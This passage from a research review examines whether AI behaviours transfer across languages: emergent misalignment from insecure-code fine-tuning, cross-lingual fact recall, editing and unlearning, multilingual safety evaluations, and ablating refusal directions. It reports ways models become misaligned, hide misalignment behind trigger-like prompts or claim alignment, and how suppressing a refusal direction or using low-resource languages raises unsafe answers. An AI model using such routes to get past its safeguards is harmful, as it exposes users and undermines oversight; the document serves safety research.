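In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The code alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

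One explanation is that a model has a latent for the kind of author it is imitating, and that training on bad code shifts this latent towards a malicious author, which affects everything the model writes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions that four unrelated domains shared and that the model had before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) similarly found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls this misalignment.

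If several languages share this latent, harmful English examples should also affect answers in Yoruba. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested this by fine-tuning Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models (3.35 billion parameters) from the company Cohere, on harmful English text. The models were then tested in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, most strongly in those whose representations overlapped most with a "misalignment direction" that the languages seem to share.

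This resembles the toxicity result, where English training worked best in languages that mGPT already represented much like English. But it is weaker as a prediction because researchers find a misalignment direction by studying models that are already misaligned, so overlap with that direction may partly describe the transfer instead of predicting it.

Tiny Aya is also an unusually favourable case for transfer. Cohere trained it on 70 languages, including all eight in the test, and balanced the data so that smaller languages were well represented (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, *Tiny Aya*, 2026). Its transfer to Hausa and Yoruba doesn't show that the same would happen in a model trained on very little text in either language.

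### How robust is emergent misalignment?

The usual test has a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition excludes nonsense, but it can make equal rates of harm look different across languages. Suppose training makes 30% of answers harmful in both English and Yoruba, and 90% of the English answers are coherent but only 40% of the Yoruba ones are. If harm and coherence are independent, the measured misalignment rates are 27% in English and 12% in Yoruba.

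Lost ability can also raise the misalignment rate, because a bad answer may come from incompetence rather than misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the two are hard to tell apart, and that a reported rate depends on the training data, the model, the judge and the thresholds.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, showed how a superficial feature of the data can mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result mainly undermines claims that training can reverse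 it quickly and lastingly.

A model with a low rate of misaligned answers may still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave many on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. A prompt in Hausa resembles English training data less than an English prompt does, so a low rate in Hausa could likewise mean that the prompt doesn't trigger the behaviour.

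Researchers also disagree about whether there is a single misalignment direction for languages to share. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues) found that different misaligned models converge on similar representations. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a LessWrong post, compared six misaligned models and found several independent directions. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice were almost at right angles to those from models trained on profanity or malicious text. Misaligned models' "persona" can also be inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers yet identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

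The task in the training data also affects how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) crossed three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising, and found that misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. Translating a question changes neither its topic nor its task, so this finding suggests fairly broad transfer between languages. In the paper's experiments with synthetic data, misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had learned well.

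### Can a model use a fact it learned in another language?

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. They did this separately in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, then asked the questions in all five languages. Another model checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Scores were 82 to 99 in the language used for teaching and 4 to 16 in the others.

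The model often did much better when the researchers told it to answer in the language it had learned the facts in. The table shows the results for the model taught in English.

| Language of the question | Score after teaching in English | Gain from answering in English | Score after teaching in the language of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 11 | +61 | 90 |
| Russian | 15 | +30 | 95 |
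| Chinese | 14 | +29 | 82 |
| Turkish | 10 | +27 | 99 |

The German questions must therefore have activated most of the facts, and the model mainly failed to express them in German. In the other three languages, the gain closed only part of the gap, so recognition probably failed in many cases too. The gains also varied with the language in which the model was taught. A model taught in German gained only 5 points on Russian questions by answering in German.

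Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They taught similar facts to Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 in 27 languages, one at a time, and tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script. Teaching raised the probability that a model gave to the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in the language used for teaching. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

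The middle figure may overstate how well the questions work. To calculate the probability of each word, the researchers give the model the correct answer up to that word. A model that has memorised a sentence can often finish it from its opening words without using the question. Xiang and colleagues had their models write whole answers, which avoids this problem.

### Are facts from pretraining missing or merely out of reach?

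Facts from pretraining are harder to study, because a model may have learned the same fact separately in several languages. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) addressed this by mixing languages within a multiple-choice question, for example by translating only the correct option. Models did worse on these questions than on the English versions. This suggests that they struggle to connect knowledge across languages, although the unusual mix of languages could lower scores by itself.

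*ECLeKTic* (2025) tested whether models could retrieve facts both in the language in which they appeared in training and in other languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model at the time, transferred 65% of the facts it could retrieve in the original language. That is far better than the scores for fictitious authors, perhaps because pretraining offers many more chances to connect a name with its equivalents in other languages.

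In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the model has the knowledge but fails to reach it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions that require two facts, such as the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. The model answered Washington in English and Toronto in Italian. Many of the neurons involved were the same in both languages, including some that represent the United States. But an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, picked out the United States in English and Canada in Italian. Strengthening the neurons for the United States and weakening those for Canada changed the Italian answer to Washington.

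This is good evidence that the model could reach the right answer in that case, but the general claim is less well supported. The model answered only 23.0% of such questions correctly even in English, and 8.8% in Hebrew. Sun and colleagues then used 2,000 Japanese examples to retrain the 40 attention heads they judged most important, which raised average accuracy across eight languages by 3.3 points. Retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised it by 2.2 points. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on repairing the heads they blame for the errors.

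### Does an edit in English change the fact elsewhere?

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact with another. *Breaking Boundaries* (2024) gives the example of replacing Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom. If all languages relied on the same stored fact in the same way, an edit made in English would change the answer in every language.

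Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested whether edited facts carry over between languages in Llama 3.1 8B. An edit succeeded if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. With the editing method AlphaEdit, English edits succeeded 97.0% of the time in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Chance probably doesn't explain the Hindi, Chinese and Urdu results, even though they are close to 50%. Another method, MEMIT, succeeded only 5% of the time in English and less than 10% in those three languages, so the model usually still favors the old answer when an edit doesn't work.

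The equations behind these methods show where the loss occurs. An English edit teaches an MLP layer to add a vector r₁ to its output when it processes the subject of the fact in English. Suppose that the Hindi version needs a different addition, r₂, and that Hindi text triggers only a fraction α of the edit. The model then receives αr₁, so it is off by r₂ − αr₁. If r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥, where r⊥ is the part at right angles to r₁, the squared error relative to the size of r₁ is

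(γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖².

For example, let r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.5, 1) and α = 0.4. The Hindi text receives αr₁ = (0.4, 0), which falls short of r₂ by (0.1, 1). Raising α to 0.5 would remove the error of 0.1 in the first coordinate, but the error of 1 in the second would remain because the English edit has no component in that direction.

In Llama, α for single edits peaked at about 0.4 in German and stayed below 0.08 in Hindi and Urdu. The part at right angles was the larger obstacle. When Verma and colleagues trained the model to represent the languages more alike, α rose substantially, but the edits carried over only somewhat better. Of the three steps, α roughly corresponds to recognition, and the missing part at right angles roughly corresponds to expression, since the layer has to produce a different output for a Hindi answer.

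These results are about what editing methods write into a model. Verma and colleagues note that the model may not store the fact in the layer they edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) concludes that edits suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it. So a failed edit doesn't show that each language has its own copy of the fact.

### Does forgetting in one language carry over?

Unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never learned certain information. In some of the early work across languages, Lu and Koehn studied how models forget misinformation and saw performance fall in unrelated languages, according to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They attributed the pattern mainly to how much data each language has. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that the languages' structure and vocabulary matter too. It also found that unlearning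 stayed largely specific to one language, and that unlearning in French could affect English more than the reverse.

Xiang and colleagues tested unlearning on their fictitious authors. They used DPO, with a reply such as "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. The table compares transfer ratios from English for teaching and for unlearning. The unlearning ratios come from models that had been taught in the target language. The teaching ratios are upper limits, because they are calculated as if the model scored zero before it was taught.

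| Target language | Ratio for teaching facts in English | Ratio for unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| German | at most 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Turkish | at most 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Russian | at most 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Chinese | at most 0.17 | 0.00 |

The model taught in Turkish scored only 11 on the same questions in English, so it is surprising that training it to reply "I don't know" in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The English questions must have activated something that the Turkish answers depended on. Turkish and German use the Latin alphabet, unlike Russian and Chinese, which suggests that script matters. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found, in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages and can weaken considerably across scripts.

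Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. In one example, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in that script, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script. Rewording a question in English also affected how much of the fact remained accessible. Since forgetting can fail to carry over between two ways of writing the same Hindi sentence, its failure to carry over between languages is weak evidence that the model has a separate concept for each language.

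The removal method also has a large effect. The table shows Skow and colleagues' results for how much of the taught knowledge three methods removed when the question and answer were in other languages. A score of 100% means the model does no better than one that never learned the facts.

| Method | Average removal in other languages | Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | Knowledge left in the worst language |
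|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| SimNPO | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |

GradDiff carries over best, but a figure above 100% means that it pushed the correct answers below the level of a model that had never learned them, which looks more like damage than forgetting. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports a similar problem. Unlearning in English or Japanese with gradient ascent made the targeted information almost inaccessible in every language tested, while unlearning in Arabic worked less well. In another test, which used a different method in Arabic, the information that the model was supposed to keep scored 0.596 for accessibility in Arabic, on a scale from 0 to 1, but averaged only 0.030 in other languages. Strong transfer can therefore mean that the training harmed the other languages in general.

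Even successful unlearning may not remove the information. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning changed the model's later layers most and left the early and middle layers largely unchanged. They concluded that the training mainly suppresses answers and leaves much of the underlying knowledge intact.

### Do dispositions carry over better than facts?

In published results, dispositions such as refusal and misalignment seem to transfer across languages better than facts do. English refusal training had a transfer ratio of 0.98 in German, against at most 0.12 for English facts. In Tiny Aya, misalignment spread to all the languages tested, whereas facts taught in one language raised the probability of the correct answer in other languages by an average of only 0.14. But these experiments differ in ways that favour dispositions.

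Facts might look much more transferable if researchers tested them with a choice between two answers. A question about a fictitious author's birthplace has one correct answer, which the model has to produce in the target language, whereas a judge will count any of the many ways a model can refuse or misbehave. The test for edits is also easier, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, and English edits passed it in more than half of the Hindi cases.

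The datasets also differ in how many examples teach the same thing. Almost 2,900 examples in the English refusal data teach the same behaviour, and each could strengthen the same link between harm and refusal. The 4,000 questions about fictitious authors each teach a different fact. A fairer experiment would teach one fact through thousands of varied examples, in the same model and languages as the refusals.

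Unlearning offers a closer comparison. Answering "I don't know" is a disposition, and Xiang and colleagues trained it on the same facts and the same type of model. It carried over from English to German and Turkish several times as well as the facts did, but to Russian and Chinese no better than the facts did. These results don't support a general rule that dispositions carry over better than facts. The disposition was also tied to particular authors, so the model still had to recognise the author in the other language before it could answer "I don't know".

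That need to match individuals across languages may be the main difference. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained models on arithmetic in two languages. The models used largely the same internal space for answers in both, but didn't always match each number with its counterpart. After training on addition and subtraction, a task about sums of zero carried over well, but one about sums of one did not. Both carried over when the researchers replaced subtraction with a task that depends on the order of the numbers. They expect models to be similarly less reliable at aligning people and things that are rarely mentioned. During pretraining, a model has many chances to connect harm in English with harm in Turkish, but none to connect two mentions of an author whom researchers invented afterwards. Poor transfer of such facts is therefore only weak evidence against a shared concept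 of harm.

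## In which languages, and for which harms, does safe behaviour weaken?

In training experiments, researchers know which language the training data is in. But developers don't disclose how much of their safety training is in each language, so researchers can't calculate a transfer ratio from the unsafe answers of finished models. Those answers can still show whether refusals weaken in particular languages or for particular kinds of harm. If a model uses one concept of harm across languages, it should reliably refuse much the same requests in all of them.

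In 2023, several research groups found that models answered harmful requests more often in low-resource languages than in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) still warns that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages. Recent measurements don't consistently show this pattern, and some models are least safe in English.

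### What do developers and government institutes report?

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the new model, gives separate results for seven languages. The table shows them as rates of unsafe responses, except for one row, which shows how often Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

| Model | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Hindi |
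|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.36% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.34% | 0.36% | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.54% | 1.96% | 2.66% | 2.91% | 1.81% | 2.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.05% | 1.61% | 1.64% | 1.21% | 1.61% |
| Opus 4.6, harmless requests refused | 0.37% | 0.54% | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.82% | 1.09% | 1.06% |

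Both Opus models were least safe in English. Sonnet 4.5 was safest in English, and Haiku 4.5 was safest in English and French. The differences are small, and Anthropic gives no error bars for individual languages. None of the seven languages is low-resource by its share of Common Crawl, so these results don't test the 2023 finding.

Opus 4.6 answered about a seventh as many harmful requests in Arabic as in English, but it also refused three times as many harmless ones. The model seems to refuse more readily in Arabic rather than recognise harm better. Hindi and Korean fit the same pattern. Russian is an exception, because the model answered fewer than half as many harmful requests as in English while refusing about the same number of harmless ones.

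Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, cover the same seven languages but report only a combined rate. Without a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's request), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of requests, the rate could be about 96% in six languages and 87% in the seventh. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own website, the combined rate was 99.53%.

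These cards show larger differences between kinds of harm. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful request about child safety, to 99.28% of risky requests about suicide and self-harm, and to 96.89% of those about disordered eating. Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse than Opus 5 overall, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit drug request but then give related practical details, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading often counted these details as harmful. The model evidently recognised the danger in these cases, so they are not evidence that it lacks the concept. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports its main results on harmful requests by category of harm rather than by language.

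Government institutes have tested a wider range of languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its account, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, in February 2025, so both models are old by now.

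On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model scored higher. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, including Chinese and Japanese as well as Swahili, but all stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single kind of harm.

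Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these. In most languages, protection was strongest against copyright violations and plagiarism. On privacy, one model did about 8% worse in English than in its best other language, and the other did about 14% worse. This comparison makes English look worse than it is, because the best of several languages will often beat English by luck alone.

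Shared behaviour also has to be checked prompt by prompt, because a model can behave differently in two languages even when the averages are similar. Unacceptable answers were about as common in Cantonese as in English, but they often came from different prompts. Prompts that got an acceptable answer only in English were as common as those that got one only in Cantonese.

Automatic grading makes such checks harder. Vij and colleagues' judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. These disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages being measured. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

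### Separating the reasons for an unsafe answer

A model may give an unsafe answer in Swahili because it is unsafe in every language, because the request is hard to judge in any language, because the model handles Swahili poorly, or because something is wrong with that one request in Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these reasons using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers.

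The Stanford researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were small, fast models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model with up to four settings for how random its answers are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two of the researchers checked 300 of them and agreed with its safety judgments 93% and 97% of the time.

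They modelled the probability that configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe it is in this language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
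| γ | How much harder the language makes all prompts, for all configurations |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are 0 by definition. Suppose α is 2, θ is 1 and β is 0. The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(2 × 1) = 0.88. Now suppose that in Swahili the configuration is slightly less safe (δ = −0.2) and the language is slightly harder (γ = 0.1). If the prompt has no special problem in Swahili (τ = 0), the chance is σ(2 × (0.8 − 0.1)) = 0.80. If τ is 1, the chance is σ(2 × (0.8 − 1.1)) = 0.35. Most of the fall from 0.88 to 0.35 comes from this one prompt's special problem in Swahili, but someone who saw only those two figures might blame the language.

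The answers alone can't determine all these terms. If γ for Swahili goes up by 0.3 and τ for every Swahili prompt goes down by 0.3, every prediction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and kept their τ close to 0. They also assumed that most other prompts have a small τ. They tested the choice of prompts on simulated data in which half the prompts behaved differently across languages, in a realistic pattern. Of the 40 chosen, 27% were prompts that behaved differently, compared with 50% for a random choice. Even with these assumptions, τ can't be used to detect a problem that affects all Swahili prompts equally, because that would appear in γ.

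### Do models refuse different harms for the same reason?

A single θ for each configuration makes sense only if configurations that refuse one kind of harmful prompt also tend to refuse others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables, or factors, that explain the correlations among many results. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it accounts for. On MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest. On XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, the ratio was 3.31, just above their threshold of 3 for using one factor.

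They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. Their analysis doesn't establish this, because it compares models with each other and doesn't look inside any of them. Students who study more tend to do better in both French and maths, even though the subjects need different skills. Similarly, a developer that does more safety training of every kind will produce a model that refuses more requests for help with theft and more requests for hate speech, whether or not one mechanism handles both.

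The 61 configurations also include the same models run with different settings, so they aren't independent. Changing the randomness settings moved a model's θ by only 0.04 on average, while different models with similar unsafe response rates differed by 0.47. xAI's Grok accounts for 16 of the configurations, and the eight that don't reason before answering had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 across all configurations. A large gap between one group and the rest could produce much of the dominant factor by itself.

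Prediction across languages is better evidence that something is shared. The researchers fitted the model to nine languages and predicted which responses in the tenth would be safe. The predictions had an average AUROC of 0.875, meaning a random safe response got a higher score than a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Predictions based only on each configuration's average safety had an AUROC of 0.70. The improvement shows that a prompt that is hard in nine languages is usually hard in the tenth. But a language model with a separate concept of harm for each language could show the same pattern, because the prompts are translations of each other and a request that is blatant in one language is blatant in the others.

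### Why would a model be less safe in English?

The unsafe response rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. When each model is counted once, with its standard settings, English had the highest rate in 6 of 16. Four of those six are two Grok releases, each tested with and without reasoning, so the result depends on a few developers' choices. OpenAI's models fit the older finding better and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

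Grok may look safer in other languages only because it doesn't understand the questions. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to find responses that showed signs of incomprehension, such as asking for a translation. The table shows Grok's unsafe response rate before and after they excluded those responses and a few requests that xAI's system had blocked.

| Language | Unsafe response rate | After exclusions |
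|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension of this kind explains almost none of the difference. Partial understanding is harder to rule out, because the researchers counted every refusal of a harmful request as understanding, even if the model had recognized only one alarming word in a Javanese sentence. They also compared 300 responses by hand and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages, which is compatible with either explanation.

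Poor translations don't explain the result well either, because they would probably make other languages look less safe than English, and they would affect every developer's models. The result also appeared on XSafety, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, though these included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than before. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

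Zhang and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. A model might recognise harm equally well in English and Bengali but refuse in English only when the signs of harm are stronger, perhaps because most of its helpfulness training was in English. Of the three steps, recognition would be the same in both languages and the link would differ. The results for Opus 4.6 in Arabic and Hindi give some support to this explanation.

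Testing this would require harmless requests matched to the harmful ones, which MultiJail doesn't include. However, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as benign or mostly open to a benign reading, and one prompt asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card. A model that refused that request in Bengali but answered it in English would not be safer in Bengali.

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where they more often refused a prompt on some of the ten attempts and answered it on others. These mixed responses suggest that the model detects some signal of harm, but that the signal is often close to the threshold for refusing. A model with no concept of harm in Javanese would probably answer most of these requests every time.

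### Which requests become harder in another language?

In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than in English by more than the language's overall effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The kind of harm seems to matter less. Language and kind of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ, and the rest depends on the individual prompt.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that large values of τ are concentrated in physical harms such as theft, property crime and weapons. They cite earlier evidence that models represent physical concepts less similarly across languages than abstract ones. For each of several kinds of harm, the table shows how often models responded safely and the average of its τ values that are among the 100 largest.

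| Kind of harm | Safe responses | Average τ in the top 100 | Number in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 86.5% | 3.90 | 2 |
| Weapons | 89.0% | 2.70 | 16 |
| Theft | 90.6% | 4.02 | 18 |
| Fraud and deception | 91.6% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Violence and incitement | 92.7% | 2.44 | 23 |
| Discrimination and injustice | 93.3% | 2.17 | 9 |
| Self-harm | 94.6% | 1.93 | 3 |

The average for theft depends heavily on a single prompt about starting a car without its key. This prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language. Without those seven values, the average for theft falls from 4.02 to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The average for weapons is more robust. It is still about 2.4 without its two largest values, which come from different prompts.

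The car prompt also shows how a translation can make a harmless answer look like a safety failure. The Bengali version asks how to warm up a car, so a model that answers it may have correctly recognised the request as harmless. In another Bengali prompt, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. That prompt is one of only two in the child-abuse row.

Across all the prompts, though, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. This is the square of the correlation between τ and automatic scores of translation quality, which was around −0.10. The figure can be this low even if bad translations matter a great deal, because there are few of them. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and judged only 40 poor or unintelligible. The average τ was 0.58 for these and 0.13 for good translations. Six of the 50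 largest values of τ came from severe mistranslations, where chance would predict about two.

The automatic scores also correlated weakly with the native speakers' ratings, averaging 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese, so they could miss much of the effect of translation. But the native speakers' ratings were themselves almost unrelated to τ, with a correlation of −0.01. Most of the variation in τ must have other causes, and some of it is probably noise. Three judge models disagreed more often about responses to the prompts with the largest values of τ, although this disagreement explains little of τ overall.

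A prompt that was harder in one language than in English tended to be harder in several others too, which may sometimes be because the English wording is unusual. For example, "hotwire" strongly suggests theft, while even an accurate translation may describe starting a car without its key more neutrally. A refusal in English may then depend partly on a familiar term that the other languages lack. This would be a difference in surface cues, not in whether the languages share a concept of theft.

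### Are local harms harder to recognise?

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues distinguished between global harms, which people recognise almost everywhere (such as a threat of violence), and local harms, which depend on a particular culture or history (such as a slur that refers to one country's past). A concept of harm shared across languages should work best for global harms, because a model can learn about them from text in any language.

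Zhang and colleagues took 30 prompts with perfect translations but very large values of τ, and asked native speakers whether a cultural or conceptual mismatch might explain those values. The speakers found a mismatch in 12 of the prompts. One Bengali prompt is a request for an American politician's Social Security number, and another mentions the FBI and American extradition law. In five of the 12, the translation kept the meaning, but the request seemed less threatening or less specific, or its tone changed. The researchers consider cultural mismatch a plausible contributor but haven't confirmed that it is a cause. They don't report how often native speakers would find such mismatches in prompts with a small τ, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusually high.

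These failures could occur in Bengali even if the model uses the same general concept of harm in every language, because its knowledge of specific dangers may not carry over. To refuse to look up a Social Security number, a model has to know that criminals can use the number to impersonate its owner, and then apply its concept of harm. It may have learned this in English but fail to use it when the question is in Bengali, much as models taught about fictitious authors in one language often failed to recall the facts in another.

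What counts as harmful can also differ between countries. The joint exercise by government institutes used a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether models would help violate copyright. The Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues note that the prompt was therefore no longer a valid test there. A model that refused the prompt in every language would look consistent, but in Canada it would be refusing a lawful request.

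Both MultiJail and the joint exercise mainly use existing prompts translated into other languages. They therefore test how well a model recognises American or Japanese dangers in Bengali or Cantonese, but much less how well it recognises dangers that only Bengali or Cantonese speakers would know. A model could refuse every translated prompt and still miss a local slur or a scam common in Bangladesh. Prompts that native speakers write for their own culture would test this better, but without matching English versions it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from the language or the prompt.

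## Is refusal driven by the same internal direction in every language?

Researchers can test directly whether a model refuses in Bengali for the same reason as in English by finding the mechanism that drives refusal in English and changing it while the model responds in Bengali. If the model then stops refusing, refusal in both languages depends on that mechanism. The model's answers alone can't show this, because two separate mechanisms could produce the same refusals.

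### Measuring the direction

Researchers usually start by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, as described earlier. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this separately for each language, with 128 prompts of each kind. They used a harmful prompt only if the model leaned towards refusing it. The subtraction gives many candidate directions, and they chose the one with the largest effect on refusals.

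The researchers then suppressed or strengthened this direction and counted the unsafe answers. Suppressing it tests whether refusals depend on it, and strengthening it tests whether it can cause them. The second test doesn't depend on the model detecting harm, because the researchers supply the signal themselves.

### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues machine-translated 572 harmful English test prompts into 13 other languages. A moderation model graded English translations of the answers. The table shows unsafe response rates in six of the 14 languages before any intervention.

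| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Suppressing the English direction sharply increased unsafe answers in the other languages, in models from four families. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well. In the three models above, suppressing any one of these directions brought unsafe response rates close to 90% or higher in nearly every language. Even in Yoruba, suppressing the English direction raised Gemma's rate from 57% to 87%, so about 70% of the model's original refusals in Yoruba depended on a direction calculated entirely from English prompts.

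Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered Gemma's unsafe response rate to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable. If the Thai and German directions are nearly parallel, suppressing one also suppresses the other. Yoruba was again the exception, as its direction had little effect on most other languages, though it worked somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

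Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses. They apply this limit loosely, since they include Thai even though Qwen gave unsafe answers to 21% of the Thai requests.

### If the direction is shared, why does the model answer in Yoruba?

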